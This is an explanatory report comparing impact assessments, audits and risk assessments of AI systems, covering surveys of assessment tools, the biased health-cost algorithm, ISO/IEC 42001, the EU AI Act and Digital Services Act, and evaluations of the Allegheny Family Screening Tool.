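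Between May 2019 and December 2020, Ayling and Chapman collected 169 English-language documents on AI ethics published since 2016. Most contained only principles or discussion, but 39 offered something an organisation could use, and about half of these dated from 2020. Ayling and Chapman defined impact assessment as predicting a system's effects before launch, and audit as examining a system in use. Under these definitions, they counted 16 impact assessments, 16 audits, and seven technical or design tools, such as bias-testing software and workshop materials.

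| Method | Number of the 16 impact assessments that included it |
|---|---|
| Checklist or questionnaire | 16 |
| Risk assessment | 10 |
| Governance process | 7 |
| Participation process | 5 |
| Procurement process | 5 |
| Baseline study | 1 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 1 |
| Expert committee | 1 |
| Life-cycle assessment | 0 |
| Measurement of change | 0 |

The bottom rows of the table show that only one of the 16 instruments included a baseline study, which any later measurement of effects depends on. None included measurement of change, but this is less telling because Ayling and Chapman had defined impact assessment as something done before launch. That definition doesn't excuse the missing baseline studies, since they also belong before launch. None of the instruments included a life-cycle assessment, so they also gave little coverage to energy and materials.

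The result for participation seems to conflict with the later review by Stahl and colleagues, who found that most of the 38 impact assessments they examined involved stakeholders. The two teams examined different sets of documents, which may explain some of the difference. They may also have counted different things, because Ayling and Chapman looked for a process for involving stakeholders, and an instrument can include an instruction to "consult stakeholders" without providing one.

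Only four of the 16 audits used a checklist. The audits relied more on documentation, formal reports and governance procedures, as expected when someone outside an organisation has to verify what it did. Yet few of the 39 tools involved outsiders. Developers, quality assurance staff and the people delivering a product did most of the work, and managers read the results. Users helped apply only two of the tools.

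Ayling and Chapman report that five out of 35 tools had some form of external verification, though their study covers 39. That count may be too high, because it includes tools such as incident databases, which make information public but don't require anyone to check a particular system. They name only the standards from the engineering body IEEE as requiring outside verification.

The study is limited because a small team coded the documents and some tools could have gone into either main category. Ayling and Chapman also wrote that no regulation required such assessments in this field, which was not quite right. Canada's directive already required them, and Canada's questionnaire was one of the 39 tools in the study. The findings describe the tools' instructions at the end of 2020, and organisations may have done more or less than those instructions said. But they support a fairly strong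 conclusion that most "impact assessments" of AI at that time were questionnaires that organisations filled in about themselves.

### How the yardstick decides what an assessor finds

Another way to distinguish the types is by the criteria they use. On this view, an auditor compares a system with a principle or standard, while an impact assessor looks for specific effects on specific people. The American health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a substitute for their needs is a good test of this distinction.

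Health systems used the software's risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra-care programmes with limited places. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with differences such as more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

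The cause was the developers' choice of what to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their care costs more. Software that predicts spending will therefore tend to rank a white patient above an equally sick Black patient. This is called label bias because the error is in the outcome the developers trained the software to predict.

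An auditor could easily have missed the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. It would have passed an audit that required equally accurate predictions for every racial group and compared predicted costs with actual costs.

An impact ratio could have been misleading. Suppose a health system has 10,000 patients, 1,200 Black and 8,800 white, and the programme has 300 places. These totals are invented, but the percentages of Black patients among those selected are real.

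| | Black patients selected | White patients selected | White rate ÷ Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that predicts cost (17.7% Black) | 53 of 1,200 (4.4%) | 247 of 8,800 (2.8%) | 0.64 |
| Disparity removed (46.5% Black) | 140 of 1,200 (11.7%) | 160 of 8,800 (1.8%) | 0.16 |

An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule from employment would report that the original software disadvantaged white patients, and removing the bias would make the ratio look much worse. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the ratio ignores how sick the patients are, which is what matters for the programme.

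Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by measuring the system's effects, comparing the illness of patients who had the same score. Checking the system against a suitable principle could also have exposed it. An auditor working from the principle "extra care should go to the patients who need it most" would have asked what the score represented. It predicted future spending, which would have been a reason for concern before anyone had analysed any patient records. However, the auditor could not have known how many Black patients were missing out on extra care. A health system might also have replied that spending was a reasonable sign of need, and the auditor would have needed data on illness to show how poor a sign it was.

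The health care case does not show that one type of assessment is better, because finding the bias depended on measuring patients' need for care. An auditor with the wrong metric would have missed the bias, and so would an impact assessor who measured only whether the programme saved money.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its goal can make an unfair policy look respectable. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. Auditors would also have to name every substitute measure and explain why it represents the real goal.

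That requirement would be a clear improvement on the usual bias audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu think it would have prevented developers from treating the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. This seems too optimistic, because a developer could have named cost as the substitute for need, given a plausible reason, and moved on. Auditors should also test the explanation against data, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

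Ragnedda and Ruiu also say that replacing cost with a closer measure of need caused the rise to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues' more careful summary gives 46.5% as the result of remedying the disparity, so that patients with the same score are equally sick, whatever their race. Any particular replacement for cost might only partly remedy the disparity. A count of chronic conditions, for instance, could still miss undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care.

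### Where the contrast holds and where it breaks down

Checking compliance with a standard and assessing an effect differ most clearly in the evidence they require. An auditor can check whether the employer explains rejections within 14 days by using the employer's letters and a log of requests, without comparing them with another employer's or an earlier year's. To find out whether the video stage drove disabled people away, an assessor needs to know how many would have applied without it, which isn't in any of the employer's documents.

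The two kinds of finding also have different uses. When an employer fails a requirement, the requirement usually shows what the employer has to do next, such as sending the letters on time. An estimate that 80 disabled applicants have gone missing may point to a more serious problem, but it doesn't show how to fix it.

The contrast does not hold when assessors have to interpret what they find. A fall in the number of disabled applicants is a bad effect only if people ought to have an equal chance to apply, which is a principle. Principles also depend on effects, because an auditor can hardly judge whether an employer treats applicants "fairly" without knowing what happens to them. The main difference is often where the assessor starts. An auditor starts with a commitment and looks for evidence that someone has kept or broken it, while an impact assessor starts with the people concerned and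 looks for what has changed for them.

Many instruments deliberately combine set principles or rules with an assessment of effects. UNESCO organises its questionnaire by principle and has officials list effects under each one. A human rights impact assessment examines effects on people against a list of rights from international law. New York's bias audit measures an outcome by a method set out in the city's rules.

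Canada's questionnaire mixes them in a less satisfactory way, because its deduction for safeguards can lower a system's level even if the expected effects on people stay the same.

*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combines the two more openly. Evaluators answer surveys about a system's possible impacts, use a matrix to grade its impact level against a set of AI principles, and get recommendations suited to that level. The method is partly a response to VCIO, an earlier scheme that rates how well a system complies with values such as privacy and justice. VCIO sets no minimum, and its ratings do not depend on how risky the technology is. A music recommender and a tool that screens families for child abuse could therefore earn the same rating for transparency, although a failure would matter far more in the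 screening tool.

Adding impact levels deals with that problem in principle. Corrêa and colleagues have released their materials and a simple demonstration, adapted to Brazil. However, the levels still come from surveys about what a system might do. If the makers of the health care software had believed cost was a fair measure of need, they could have answered such a survey honestly and received a reassuring grade for fairness.

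## Laws and standards that require several types at once

Three regimes require more than one type of assessment: the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which organisations adopt voluntarily, and two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Combining types can help because developers who misjudge their own system in one survey are unlikely to correct the mistake in a second one, while someone with a different task or different evidence is more likely to notice it.

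### ISO/IEC 42001

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Makers and users of AI that adopt the standard must carry out a risk assessment, a system impact assessment and an internal audit.

The risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives for AI. Staff identify what could help or hinder those objectives, and estimate how likely each one is and what its consequences would be for the organisation, individuals and society. They compare the results with the organisation's criteria for acceptable risk and decide which risks to deal with first.

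The impact assessment covers how deploying the system, using it as intended or misusing it in foreseeable ways could affect individuals, groups and societies. It does not cover the organisation's own interests. The standard requires the organisation to consider the findings in its risk assessment.

If the employer's objective for its video stage is to fill vacancies within 30 days, its risk assessment would probably list software failures, discrimination claims and bad hires. A disabled person who sees the word "video" and doesn't apply causes the employer no delay and makes no claim, so staff working from the objective could easily overlook them. The staff would be more likely to notice such a person if they started with the people affected.

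The internal audit checks whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether people follow it in practice. If the employer's rules require a signed impact assessment before launch, and the auditor finds one signed two weeks before, the employer has complied with that requirement. The assessment's prediction that the video stage will deter nobody may still be wrong. The auditor might ask how the team reached that prediction, but doesn't have to redo it.

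| Duty | Who performs it | When | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The organisation | At planned intervals and when something significant changes | Its own objectives and risk criteria | The organisation |
| System impact assessment | The organisation | At planned intervals and when something significant changes | Consequences for people and society, with no fixed limit | The organisation, and others if it chooses |
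| Internal audit | Impartial staff or hired auditors | At planned intervals | The standard and the organisation's own rules | The relevant managers |
| Certification audit (optional) | An outside certification body | Before certification, then usually every year | The standard | The organisation gets the report, while outsiders usually see only the certificate |

#### What the two 2025 standards add

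ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but gives few instructions for doing one. ISO/IEC 42005 explains when to start, who should take part, who approves the result, and what to record about the data, the model and the people affected. It covers benefits as well as harms, and suggests ways to coordinate the work with privacy and human rights assessments. It also says organisations should decide in advance which uses are sensitive enough for closer review and which they will not allow. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it, and they still decide which uses belong in each category.

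ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules for certification bodies, the firms that certify management systems. For example, it covers what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The general rules forbid a certification body from advising a client on the management system it certifies. This makes the certification audit more independent than the internal one, although the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

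An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not any particular product. A vendor could truthfully advertise its certificate even if its CV-screening tool selected women at 60% of the rate for men.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CV tool, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.

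#### Articles 9 and 43: the provider

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures to reduce them until any remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and update the risk assessment with what it learns after launch.

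Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. For example, the CV tool's vendor can warn recruiters not to stop at the first page of the ranking, but it can't ensure that they follow the warning.

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, which is the Act's closest equivalent to an audit. It tests whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The assessment takes place before the system goes on the market, and again if someone substantially modifies it.

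For most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark. By Hasan and colleagues' definition this isn't an audit, because no independent party takes part. Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition can assess themselves only if they have fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do the checks. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure.

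#### Article 27: some deployers

The vendor may not know where a customer will use its system or on whom. Article 27 of the EU AI Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The deployers listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

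The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm those people might suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

Article 27 requires an "impact assessment" that covers predicted harms but not benefits or measured effects. Despite its name, it is therefore closer to an ethical risk assessment, though one about particular people in a particular place. The deployer does not have to consult those people. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for affected people to take an active part.

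A public hospital that used the CV tool would have to carry out the assessment, but a private employer using the same high-risk system on the same kinds of people would not. The vendor would have assessed the risks in general, but the AI Act would not require anyone to assess them for that employer's applicants.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. Public bodies generally also have to put a summary in a public EU database, but banks and insurers do not. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) recommends giving oversight authorities enough money, staff and technical support. Without them, an authority could file the forms it receives without reading them.

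*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposed the main elements of a template for these assessments. Mantelero later wrote an unofficial advice note for EU-funded researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores. It doesn't average across rights, so a gain on one right can't offset harm to another.

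#### The data protection impact assessment

The private employer does have one relevant duty under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has required a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data since May 2018. These uses include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, and ranking job applicants will usually qualify.

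The employer is responsible because it decides why and how to use the data. It must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and ask for the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". It doesn't have to publish anything. If a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection regulator before starting, which Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't require, and the regulator can forbid the processing.

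| Duty | Who performs it | When | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Throughout the system's life | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Regulators on request, and the notified body if there is one |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider, or a notified body in some cases | Before sale and after substantial changes | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Regulators see the documents, and the public sees the CE mark |
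| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use, with updates | Possible harm to the rights of the people affected | The market surveillance authority, and the public in summary for most public bodies |
| Data protection impact assessment | Whoever decides how to use the data | Before processing starts | Necessity, proportionality and risks to the people whose data it is | The organisation, and the regulator if high risk remains |

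### Where the AI Act stands in December 2026

The AI Act's three assessments are not yet mandatory. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers blamed delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities.

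Older systems can stay exempt for much longer. If a vendor sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so a bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system may not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment either. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is a flaw in a safety law because it gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the product.

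#### The official template

The template for Article 27 is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, wrote the template as a questionnaire with FRA's help, following the list in Article 27. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will help them fill it in.

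The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December. This is a sensible step, as many earlier questionnaires had no such trial. It will show whether officials understand the questions, but not whether their answers are right.

#### One standard out of many

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each one after publication and puts it forward for listing in the EU's Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

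So far the Commission has listed one standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing that was later updated, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the remaining standards were still in development in October 2026.

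The standard most relevant to Article 9, prEN 18228, is one of the unfinished ones. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* describes a process in which providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and check that the controls work. The German consultation on the draft closed on 11 November, according to the German standards body DIN (2026).

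DIN describes the draft standard as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which distinguishes it from a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001. DIN also says that the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, without specifying what level is acceptable. One vendor of hiring software could tolerate a gap of two percentage points between the error rates for men and women, another could tolerate eight, and both could follow the standard as long as they had fixed and justified their limits.

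Much depends on what these standards say, so it matters who writes them and how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about the process. A disability charity can read the AI Act for free and lobby about its wording, but it will find a technical committee much harder to influence and may have to pay to read the resulting standard. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft.

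#### Testing for bias under the new rules

The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. The amendments also allow deployers and the makers of other systems to do this, if it is strictly necessary and no other data would work.

This helps with a common difficulty, since an employer can't compare disabled and non-disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled. But the organisation must not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. These are good privacy rules, but they seem to favour in-house tests over independent audits. An outside auditor who arrived a year later might be unable to repeat the employer's calculation. The new provision also does not require deployers to test, so the EU still has no equivalent of New York City's compulsory published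 bias audit.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules are for those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Unlike the AI Act, it explicitly requires an independent auditor to check the company's assessment of its own risks.

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks fall into four groups:

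- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

The platform has to consider how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising contribute to each risk. Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.

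Article 37 requires a yearly audit at the platform's expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the law, including those in Articles 34 and 35, and any commitments made under official codes of conduct. An audit firm must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are much stricter than those for most AI audits, though the platform still picks the firm.

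| Duty | Who performs it | When | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment (Article 34) | The platform | Every year and before critical new features | Four groups of risk to people and society | Regulators, then the public after the audit |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | An outside firm that the platform pays | Every year | The platform's legal duties and its commitments under codes of conduct | The platform and regulators, then the public |

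The platform must publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit report, but can remove confidential information. Platforms published the first sets in late 2024, more than a year after the first assessments were due. By then, a platform could have redesigned the feature a reader was worried about.

#### How to read an auditor's opinion

The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, then an overall opinion on the same scale. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one of 50 duties gets the same overall result as a platform that fails 30.

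Counting the individual conclusions is more informative, but a count gives every duty equal weight. A platform could truthfully announce that it had "passed 98% of its audit" whether it had failed to list a contact address or failed to protect children. Readers need to know which duties it failed and why.

Under the Digital Services Act, if the audit result isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to write a report on how it will carry them out, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The New York law doesn't require a response to the findings.

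#### Auditing a vague duty

Some of a platform's duties are easy to audit, such as publishing its terms in the right languages. It is much harder to judge whether its measures against harm to public debate are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", because the law sets no numerical standard for them.

The Commission's audit rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject them but has few accepted alternatives. Suppose a professional networking site finds that it shows advertisements for engineering jobs mostly to men. It adds a setting that lets users ask for a wider range of jobs, and defines success as making the setting available to everyone in the EU. An auditor who accepted that benchmark would reach a positive conclusion even if only 1% of women used the setting. An auditor who instead measured who saw the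 advertisements would probably reach a negative conclusion.

An auditor who can't reach an opinion on some point must explain why. Withholding an opinion is often the more honest choice, and regulators can learn from the explanation where the law needs clearer guidance.

Civil society groups complained that the first risk assessments contained too little data to show whether the platforms' safeguards worked, and too little evidence that the platforms had consulted affected people. A weak assessment also makes the audit harder. If the networking site has never recorded who sees its job advertisements, the auditor has to collect that data, rely on the site's description, or report that the evidence is missing.

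### Can one assessment replace another?

EU lawmakers have tried to spare companies from describing the same system several times. Under the amended Article 27, a deployer can copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment into its fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them. This makes sense for facts that are the same in both assessments, such as what the system does and who can overrule it.

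An organisation may still need both assessments even when they share facts. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two in one 64-page document but has separate questions on whether each is required. Suppose a public hospital introduces the video stage. Its data protection impact assessment has to consider risks to the people whose data the hospital processes. The disabled people who saw the advertisement and didn't apply never gave it any data, so the hospital could complete that assessment properly and miss them. Article 27 requires the hospital to name every group the system is likely to affect, which at least gives it a reason to consider them.

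If the hospital instead did only the rights assessment, it would skip two steps that data protection law requires: showing that it needs the recordings, and consulting a regulator if the risk stays high.

A deployer can also rely on an earlier assessment, including the provider's, "in similar cases", under a rule reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The deployer may misjudge which cases are similar. A provider might assess its CV tool on the assumption that recruiters read the whole ranking. If the hospital's recruiters stop at the first page, which only the hospital would know, the provider's assessment describes a different use of the software.

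A certificate is an even poorer substitute for an assessment of a product. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the AI Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act and found that the standard doesn't cover planning for conformity assessment, reporting serious incidents or communicating with regulators. Organisations can also choose which of the standard's controls to apply. (BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains if companies decide they need both.) A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done work it can reuse, but it can't claim the presumption of conformity.

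EU lawmakers have come closest to letting one assessment substitute for another in the case of AI built into very large platforms. The preamble to the 2026 amendments makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining such systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit under the Digital Services Act uncovers a problem with a platform's AI, the AI Office might therefore have to gather the evidence again before acting under the AI Act.

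Risk assessments and audits are also poor substitutes for each other. Without the audit, the public would have to trust the networking site's claim that it had looked for discrimination in its job advertisements. An auditor who had no risk assessment to check would have to work out which of the site's many features might harm someone, while also reviewing dozens of other duties. The site's own engineers are much better placed to identify those features, provided they know that somebody will check their work.

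## One child welfare tool assessed in three ways

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a good test of whether different kinds of assessment find different problems, because people have examined it in all three ways. The Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Two ethicists analysed the plan, two Stanford researchers measured what changed after launch, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, audited a later version.

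### How the tool works

State law requires an investigation when a caller to the county's hotline alleges child abuse or severe neglect. Staff have discretion over other concerns, such as less severe neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool is for these discretionary reports, which made up 79% of all reports in 2017. A call screener can recommend closing the report, visiting the home to find out more, or opening an investigation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

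Screeners know what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items in county records, which is more than anyone can weigh properly during a shift. The records cover earlier child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and, in some versions, public benefits. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county wanted a single score to summarise them, especially for calls that leave the risk unclear.

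The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the county would remove the child from home. Later versions predict only whether the county will remove the child within two years. Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that a high score for repeat reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

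Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". But removal is a decision by officials, who can miss a child who is suffering or remove one who would have been safe at home. The health care algorithm that predicted costs had the same weakness.

Scores run from 1 to 20, and each covers about 5% of the children in the designers' test data. The county later removed fewer than half of the children who scored 20. Screeners see one score or label for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. Under the rules that the ACLU studied, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrules it. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the advice is to close the report. In all other cases, the screener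 gets no recommendation.

### The ethical analysis

The county commissioned *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) to judge whether using the tool would be ethical. The published text is dated eight months after the tool's launch but treats the tool as a proposal. Dare and Gambrill worked from two papers by the tool's designers and collected no data of their own. They considered possible harms one at a time, much as Hasan and colleagues recommend, but did not score or rank them.

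Dare and Gambrill mainly asked whether the tool would be better or worse than existing practice, since screeners were already making these decisions with errors and prejudices of their own. For example, families could not meaningfully consent to the use of their records, but staff were already entitled to look at those records after a call. The county had also dropped the idea of scoring every child at birth, which would have been much harder to justify.

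They took the same approach to false alarms and stigma. A high score might lead staff to treat parents as if they had already hurt a child, but even without a score, staff could jump to conclusions about poor families.

Race was the hardest issue. Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the county's child welfare system, and a tool trained on its records could perpetuate any bias in those records. Dare and Gambrill compared this with predictive policing, in which biased stops produce arrest records that lead to more stops. They thought the child welfare tool was different because a high score would prompt a home visit, where a professional could find out how the family was doing and offer help.

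This is the weakest part of the analysis. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection risk score, notes that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. An investigation also leaves a record, and the tool uses child welfare records to calculate later scores. So the difference from policing depends on what investigators do when they arrive, and the two ethicists had no evidence about that.

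They concluded that the tool was ethically appropriate, provided that the county limited who saw the scores, trained staff to expect errors, kept its interventions supportive, monitored the results, and did not use the tool as an excuse to cut child protection budgets. They also argued that there were "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate method available.

Dare and Gambrill's verdict depends heavily on their claim that predictive models make fewer errors than even very good professionals, but they did not compare this tool's errors with those of the county's screeners. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) agreed with their conclusions and repeated the claim about accuracy.

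### The impact evaluation

The county chose Stanford University through a competitive process in early 2016, before the tool's launch, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). For *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a second contractor, Hornby Zeller Associates, studied how the county had introduced the tool and what staff thought of it.

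Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, asked whether the tool and its accompanying policies had changed the accuracy, number and consistency of investigations, and whether the changes differed by age or race. They compared about 31,000 children reported to the county before the tool was introduced, between January 2015 and July 2016, with about 34,000 reported while it was in use, between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of use, when the tool gave no score unless it recognised a child on the call, so many babies went unscored.

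An investigation counted as accurate if caseworkers took further action, such as opening a case for services, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The researchers compared simple averages, looked for breaks in the monthly trends, and adjusted for differences between the families in the two periods. The table gives the adjusted results.

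| Outcome | Before the tool | With the tool | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 43.7% | 46.6% | +2.9 |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 43.0% | 49.5% | +6.5 |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 45.5% | 45.4% | −0.1 |
| Accurate decisions not to investigate | 84.7% | 83.5% | −1.2 (may be chance) |
| Share of children investigated | 48.8% | 45.7% | −3.1 (may be chance) |

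The first row amounts to about 24 additional accurately investigated children a month, almost all of them white. The researchers described the overall effect as modest and positive for some outcomes. They found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who had handled enough calls in both periods, though a group that small could reveal only a large change.

The result in the last row depends on the baseline. The share of children investigated was lower with the tool, but it had been falling by almost half a percentage point a month and stopped falling when the tool was introduced. If the decline had continued for the next 18 months, the share would have dropped by another eight points. The tool may therefore have led to more investigations than there would have been without it.

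#### Two readings of the racial gap

Allegheny County's May 2019 press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released*, presented better accuracy and smaller racial disparities as key findings. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in how outcomes had changed.

The unadjusted figures give the county some support. Before the tool, 47% of investigations of Black children and 39% of investigations of white children led to further action or another report. Afterwards, the rate for Black children was still 47%, but the rate for white children had risen to 46%, nearly closing the gap.

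The results look worse after adjustment for family circumstances. Investigations of Black children were at first 2.5 points more likely to find something than investigations of similar white children, but ended up 4.1 points less likely to. This could mean that the county was investigating too many Black families. The researchers warned that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a change in any of these figures could be an improvement or a decline.

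#### The tool was not the only change

When the county introduced the tool, it also gave screeners a bigger role in recommending decisions and required fewer home visits. Before the change, staff had to visit before closing a report if any child in the household was under seven, and the county lowered that age to four. Decisions not to investigate then became less accurate, mainly for children aged four to six, and the researchers suspected that the new visit rule was the cause.

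Dare and Gambrill had praised those visits in particular, because the designers' research suggested that they reduced racial disparities. They assumed in their analysis that the visits would continue for all children under seven. A county can easily get ethical approval for software and then change the procedures around it.

#### The second evaluation

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) repeated the exercise for a later version of the tool, covering about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The study followed the children for 180 days and added a second comparison, with reports that the county had to investigate regardless of the score.

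The chance that the county would remove a child within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points for investigated reports where staff used the score, and by 1.5 points for compulsory investigations. The 1.2-point difference is a rough guide to how much the tool might have contributed. Racial differences generally narrowed, but some of the 180-day gaps widened.

The period included the first year of COVID-19, and the researchers say it is very hard to tell what would have happened without the pandemic. With schools closed, for example, teachers had fewer chances to notice that a child was in trouble, so a fall in repeat reports does not necessarily mean that children were safer.

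### The outside audit

The county supplied the data for the third examination but did not commission it. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, by Gerchick and colleagues (2023), examines the policy choices that the designers made through seemingly technical decisions. The auditors had records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of scores from early 2021. Most of their tests concern the version in use in July 2021.

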